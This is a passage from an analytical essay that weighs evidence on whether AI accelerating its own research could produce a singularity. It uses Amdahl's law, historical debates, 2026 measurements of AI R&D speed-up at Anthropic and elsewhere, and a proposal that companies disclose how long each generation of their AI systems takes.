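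Physicists made a similar discovery about black holes. The first mathematical description, in 1916, contained a singularity at the edge of the black hole, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. The singularity at the centre remained when they changed the coordinates.

This matters for forecasts that extend METR's time horizon, which measures the longest tasks an AI system can complete by how long they would take a person. Ord thinks the time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. It could become infinite once a system can reliably do every task of the kinds in the test, even if the system lacks creativity or learns slowly from experience. So a forecast that the time horizon will become infinite is not a forecast of infinite intelligence. Test scores capped at 100 per cent have the opposite fault, because they could not show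 a singularity even if one were happening.

The choice of clock can have the same effect. Solomonoff's series has a singularity when time is measured by the calendar. But every doubling takes two years on the machine researchers' own clock, so progress measured that way is exponential and has no singularity.

The argument for a floor avoids most of these problems because it uses calendar time between events. People who measure capability on different scales can still agree on how much time passed between two advances. But they must first agree that both events were advances. If they define an advance as a doubling in some score, the scale matters again. A score that rises from 10 to 80 has doubled three times, but its logarithm to base 2 has risen from 3.3 to 6.3, which is less than one doubling. A plain count doesn't depend on the scale, but it can give a trivial project as much weight as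 a difficult one, as the count of completed projects in Kokotajlo's simulation does.

### What stayed constant in the past

The last form of the objection is that even a perfectly measured improvable share describes a period in which some things never changed, and it may not apply once those things change.

The clearest example is Yudkowsky's 2008 thought experiment, in which Intel's engineers get computers from the future in sealed boxes, so they gain only speed and cannot copy the newer designs. He guessed that this would save them about one month in eighteen, which implies an improvable share of about 6 per cent.

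If this figure is a fact about chip design, the floor is about seventeen months. But Yudkowsky points out that past data fit two descriptions of Moore's law equally well. In one, chips improve exponentially with the number of times Mars has orbited the Sun. In the other, they improve exponentially with the time researchers have spent thinking, experimenting and building. The two have always risen together because human brains have always run at the same speed. He prefers the second description because research, unlike the motion of Mars, causes better chips.

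The two descriptions lead to different predictions only if the researchers speed up. Yudkowsky imagines giving engineers who run as software chips from six doublings in the future, but no new knowledge. They would think 64 times as fast, and if their tools kept up, they would finish the next eighteen months of work in less than nine days. The same chips would hardly help human engineers. Replacing human engineers with software ones therefore raises the improvable share from about 6 per cent to 100 per cent, although the problems of chip design are the same.

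The figure of 100 per cent assumes that the engineers' robots and sensors speed up too. Yudkowsky notes that if these were the real limit, one would have to track their progress instead. Suppose that chemical treatments take two of the eighteen months and can't be sped up. The next doubling would then take the engineers two and a quarter months instead of nine days. Chemical reactions, like human brains, stayed the same throughout the history of Moore's law, but they would not speed up when the researchers did. The thought experiment therefore shows that an improvable share estimated from past progress can be far too low, but it doesn't show that the remaining share is zero.

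An online debate in 2010 was about the same question. An AI researcher had argued that each doubling of resources brings the same increase in capability, a pattern he called the curve of capability. Adding half a megabyte of memory to his computer in the late 1980s helped him about as much as later adding 2,048 megabytes to a newer one, because each upgrade doubled the total. Chess programs gained a roughly constant number of rating points from each doubling of computing power. Since each generation of chips helps to design the next, he thought recursive self-improvement was already happening and producing steady exponential growth instead of an explosion.

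He explained the pattern partly by Amdahl's law, since a new method usually speeds up only a small part of the work. He also argued that engineers always work on whatever limits them most at the time, so past growth already includes the removal of one bottleneck after another. Some people expected AI to remove today's bottlenecks, and he saw no reason to think this would have a greater effect than the earlier removals.

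Critics replied that people did the essential thinking in every case he mentioned, and that a process that needs human thought at some step can't go much faster than people think. One critic called chip design only weak self-improvement, because the limit lay outside the part that was improving. The critics saw no guarantee that, if AI took over the thinking, another bottleneck would appear in just the right place to keep growth at the old rate.

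The author answered that there would always be an outside bottleneck, because knowledge ultimately comes from observing the real world. A critic accepted this limit but thought that an AI could far surpass people before reaching it. People make far fewer observations than physics allows, and they don't draw all the conclusions they could from the ones they make. So the floor remains, but the exchange doesn't establish its length, which could be very short.

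The two sides also disagreed about how important computers were to chip design at the time, and nobody had data that could settle the matter. A participant who worked on design software said that its running time was a major bottleneck, which suggests that Yudkowsky's guess of one month was too low. Another participant thought that better design techniques would help more than faster machines. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay had suggested in 2008 that the main difficulty was getting smaller circuits to work reliably. If so, even instant design software would have saved little time.

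Part of the debate was about where a task begins and ends. One critic pointed to a code-breaking challenge to factor a 129-digit number. Early estimates of the time needed were enormous, but new algorithms let people solve it far sooner. The author replied that factoring was only a small part of a larger problem, so the overall gain was still modest. Another participant objected that one can always invent a larger problem. Each was right about the task he had in mind, so an improvable share is meaningless until someone specifies the whole task. For the argument against a singularity, that task has to be one complete round of the loop in which AI improves AI.

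The critics' point also weakens some forecasts of a singularity. Thorstad's figures for chips, which imply returns to research of about 5, come from decades in which people did the research, built the factories and decided what to make. Returns could be higher or lower when AI does this work. Solomonoff's argument is less vulnerable because it starts from the case where researchers speed up. But instead of using the historical share, it assumes that everything else speeds up with them, and there is no historical evidence for that either.

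By the 2010 argument's own test, sustained faster-than-exponential growth in any process that feeds its output back into itself would prove the argument wrong. Such growth would show that the old pattern came from human researchers, but it wouldn't show that there is no floor, because by Ord's theorem growth can stay faster than exponential even if every generation takes the same time.

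## Estimates of the share and the floor in AI development

AI companies keep records that historians of technology lack, and some of their figures became public in 2026. These figures give rough estimates of the share of AI research that AI can speed up. They include very little about how long each round of improvement takes, so the evidence on the floor is much weaker.

### Code written by AI

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The figure was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company first offered its coding tool, Claude Code. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave a similar figure for his company in April, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

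If AI speeds up only coding, the improvable share is the fraction of a researcher's time spent on coding, whether AI writes 80 per cent of the lines or all of them. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them on coding, which makes the improvable share 40 per cent. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, it takes 1.6 hours, and the week's work takes 25.6 hours instead of 40. The researcher is then about 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 24 hours would limit the gain to about 1.67 times.

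A count of lines also doesn't show how much time AI saves. If an engineer spends an hour explaining a task to Claude and checking the result, but could have written the code in an hour, Claude has written all the code and saved no time.

The eightfold rise in code per engineer since 2024 is hard to reconcile with this simple model. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, researchers working 1.67 times as fast would write only 1.67 times as much code. Either much of the extra code adds little to research, or people now use code for work they would once have done differently or not at all. Anthropic gives an example of work that would otherwise have gone undone. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them.

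In METR's note on the eightfold figure, Thomas Kwa estimated how much it would speed up research, assuming that coding used to take half of researchers' time, roughly the median answer among people he asked. If coding and other work are neither strong complements nor strong substitutes (σ = 1), research output rises with the square root of code output, so eight times as much code gives 2.8 times as much research. But code written with AI may take more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the true factor is 1.8, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the research speed-up is 2.1-fold. Kwa's central estimate of the speed-up is about 2.5-fold, and he notes that others at METR disagree. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that coding took half the time, which isn't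 based on time records.

### Trials and surveys

The same METR trial, from early 2025, is the best-known controlled test of AI's effect on programmers. METR took tasks from open-source developers' own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent. AI tools have improved a lot since then, and some of these developers had little experience with them, so the slowdown is poor evidence of AI's effect in 2026. The developers' error still matters because most of the newer figures are people's estimates of their own speed.

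In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the same kinds of project. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that by the autumn, staff were informally reporting that unreleased models sped them up about twelvefold. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk.

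Tests of single tasks give more precise results, but each covers only a small part of research. Anthropic gives every new model the same program for training a small AI system and asks it to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These numbers depend on how inefficient the original program is, so they don't mean real training runs have become 52 times as fast.

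Anthropic's researchers also tested whether a weak AI system can supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0 per cent, if the strong system did no better than its weak supervisor, to 100 per cent, if it did as well as it would have after learning from correct answers. Two people reached 23 per cent in a week. A group of AI agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size systems.

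AI is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments from its own research when someone had chosen a poor next step, and asked its models for a better one. A Claude judge that could see how each session had ended preferred the suggestions of November 2025's best model 51 per cent of the time and those of April 2026's best model 64 per cent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Choosing directions is therefore still mostly human work, but the improvement within five months suggests that it will eventually join the improvable share.

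### How fast AI research has become

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when engineers work 1.6 times as fast, AI progress as a whole becomes only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, experiments also need computing power, and some progress comes from larger training runs instead of better algorithms. In Amdahl's formula, these figures correspond to an engineering share of 35 to 44 per cent.

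The most detailed evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing test results for released and unreleased models, employee surveys, and data on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the main result as Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times.

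*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. However, the central figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at 80 per cent, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers.

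Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become for progress to double. If half of past progress came from more training compute and half from better algorithms, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If two thirds came from algorithms, the figure is 2.5 times. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. She then assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so labour has to speed up by the square of this factor, or 4 to 9 times. Because good ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, she raises the estimate to about 10.

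Amdahl's law gives a different forecast from the same figures. If researchers are ten times as fast and progress is only twice as fast, the formula gives an improvable share of 56 per cent. Progress could then never exceed 2.25 times its old pace, however much better AI became. Cotra's model has no such limit, because it assumes that more labour can always partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If researchers became a hundred times as fast, Amdahl's formula would put progress at 2.2 times its old pace, while Cotra's model would put it at 5.5 times, assuming that compute and algorithms had contributed equally and leaving out the growing difficulty of research. If AI keeps improving at these tasks, data from the next few years could show which forecast is closer.

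METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed its analysis of particular bottlenecks from the published version, so readers can't tell which ones it considered.

### The longest floor the evidence allows

A measured speed-up sets an upper limit on the floor. If an advance that used to take a year now takes six months, the floor is at most six months, so at least half of the original work was improvable. In general, if research has become S times as fast, the improvable share is at least 1 − 1/S and the floor is at most 1/S of the original interval.

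The table applies this to an advance that once took a year. The last two rows come from a survey of five AI researchers, cited in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The respondents imagined a company replacing each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person.

| Evidence | Speed-up | Improvable share, at least | Floor, at most |
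|---|---|---|---|
| METR, low end of range | 1.3 times | 23% | 9 months |
| METR, central estimate | 2 times | 50% | 6 months |
| METR, high end of range | 3 times | 67% | 4 months |
| Survey, one overall question | 5 times | 80% | 2.4 months |
| Survey, adding up separate sources | 14 times | 93% | 26 days |

METR's rows include acceleration from all causes. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the added pace, the central estimate implies a speed-up of 1.8 from AI alone, and the minimum share falls to 44 per cent.

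These rows show only how far research has already sped up, and the floor could be far lower. The survey comes closer to estimating the floor, because with 900 times as much labour the improvable work would take almost no time, and nearly all the time left would be residue. But these are guesses by five people about a situation nobody has seen. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times, and the average almost tripled when they estimated each source of speed-up separately.

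Some of the delay they had in mind probably came from a shortage of chips, which companies can relieve by buying more or using them better. Other researchers, interviewed for *AI 2027*, thought their progress would be 40 per cent slower with a tenth of the computing power. If every result needed a fixed amount of computing, it would be 90 per cent slower, so they evidently expected to make up for much of the shortage by working differently.

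### Intervals between major releases

The intervals between major releases are the easiest to observe. The table counts a release as major if it is the first in a company's main series with a new whole number, such as GPT-5 after GPT-4. For each company's latest model, the table gives a date by which the series had reached that number, so the actual interval may be shorter.

| Company | Model | Released | Months since the last |
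|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 | June 2020 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 | by November 2026 | at most 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude | March 2023 | |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | July 2023 | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | March 2024 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | May 2025 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 5 | by September 2026 | at most 16 |

OpenAI's intervals have become shorter. Anthropic's first three became longer, although METR's evidence suggests that the company's models were improving faster by the end of the period. Neither series levels off in a way that suggests a floor, but both are too short to reveal one.

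The rule is simple to apply, but companies choose version numbers partly for marketing. It also leaves out o1, with which OpenAI introduced *reasoning models* in 2024. These systems work through a problem at length before answering, and they were one of the largest changes of the period. A different rule can reverse the trend. On its chart of code output, Anthropic marks several models released without a new whole number, including Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. If these count as major, the intervals after Claude 4 are about four, two and five months, compared with fourteen months before Claude 4.

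There is little sign that the pace of AI progress has changed if only larger advances are counted. Forethought notes that it took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and about three more to get from there to o3, a reasoning model released in 2025.

Public releases also lag behind the models that companies use for their own research. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time. The three models are only one or two months apart, but each did not necessarily help to build the next. They could have come from overlapping projects, or one could be a further-trained version of another.

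### The length of training runs

Leading American companies rarely publish how long their training runs take, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the main training run of its V3 model took a little under two months in 2024, on about 2,000 chips. That is shorter than the 100 days Forethought assumed for a leading system. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that training times were growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, so the available data don't show runs shrinking towards a minimum.

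Newer figures cover the amount of computing instead of the time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. How long this takes depends on the number of chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 290 days on 10,000 chips, 29 days on 100,000 and three days on a million, provided that many chips can share the work efficiently. Knowing the amount of computing therefore isn't enough to work out how long a run took or how short one could be.

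### The size of each advance

Capability has been growing faster on most measures, but some of the acceleration began before AI could have caused it. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability, tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the change came in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon became 40 per cent faster in October 2024, when Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

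A single new method can therefore double the pace even if AI does not speed up AI research. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a larger part at Anthropic in late 2025 than they do now.

Growth in AI models' time horizons, the length of the tasks they can complete, has been uneven. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of 12 hours a year after that. The increase was more than twentyfold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so these three models alone would suggest a slowdown. Anthropic describes the wider trend as an acceleration, from one doubling every seven months to one every four. Further growth is hard to measure because Mythos Preview's time horizon of 16 hours was already near the longest that METR's tasks could measure.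 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) uses *pretraining loss*, which has no such upper limit on task length. It measures how well a system predicts text after the main training run, and a lower loss is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published OpenAI's figures and suggested that companies use such figures to set limits on development, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in reply. But the measure leaves out everything a system later learns from reinforcement learning, so it would have missed much of the progress that Epoch AI connects with reasoning models.

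Kaplan believes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capability. Part of his evidence is that most 2026 models, including some that were the most capable of their time, used modest amounts of computing. He says outsiders have usually overestimated how much they used. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that "most" allows exceptions, and that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

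If algorithms are the main source of progress, the time needed to make new chips is less likely to set a long floor. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Algorithms can be the main source of progress even if research depends heavily on computing power, because a company may use far more of it to find a better algorithm than to train the final system. In that case, the minimum time for an advance depends more on how quickly researchers can run experiments than on how long the final training run takes.

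### Ord's proposal to disclose generation times

METR's central result doesn't show whether Anthropic is getting closer to a singularity. The pace could have doubled because new generations of AI arrive twice as often, or because each brings twice the gain. By Ord's theorem, larger gains alone can't produce a singularity.

Outsiders could tell the two cases apart if governments required companies to disclose their generation times, as Ord suggests. The table gives an example of a fuller record, with invented figures in days.

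| Step | 1st generation | 2nd generation | 3rd generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and preparation | 180 | 60 | 20 |
| Main training run | 90 | 80 | 75 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Testing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 360 | 210 | 155 |

Most of the saving comes from the first row, though a fall in the total of more than half in two generations could on its own look like the start of a singularity. The main training run has hardly changed, so its share of the total has risen from 25 to 48 per cent. If that run and the testing got no shorter, every generation would take at least 105 days, which would limit progress to about three and a half generations a year. If the training run had instead fallen from 90 days to 45 and then to 20, it would probably not belong in the residue.

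Existing disclosure plans cover other quantities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic considers the division of computing power one of the easiest inputs to verify. None of these measures is a length of time, so a company could report that AI does 90 per cent of its research without revealing whether a generation takes a year or a week.

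Companies may object that such dates would help their competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its cuts to METR's assessment. They could report the dates to a regulator in confidence, or publish only how long each step took compared with the previous generation. Readers could tell from the ratios which steps were still getting shorter, but not how many days the floor might be.

A disclosure rule would also have to define when a generation ends. The first use in research would be a better choice than public release, because staff may use a new system to build its successor before it is released, as Anthropic's staff could with Mythos Preview. A rule that covered only training would still miss shorter feedback loops, such as an AI agent redesigning its own scaffold. Regular tests between generations could show whether those loops matter. If a company's AI kept getting much better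 at research while the underlying model stayed the same, the length of its training runs would no longer set a floor on how long each round of feedback takes.
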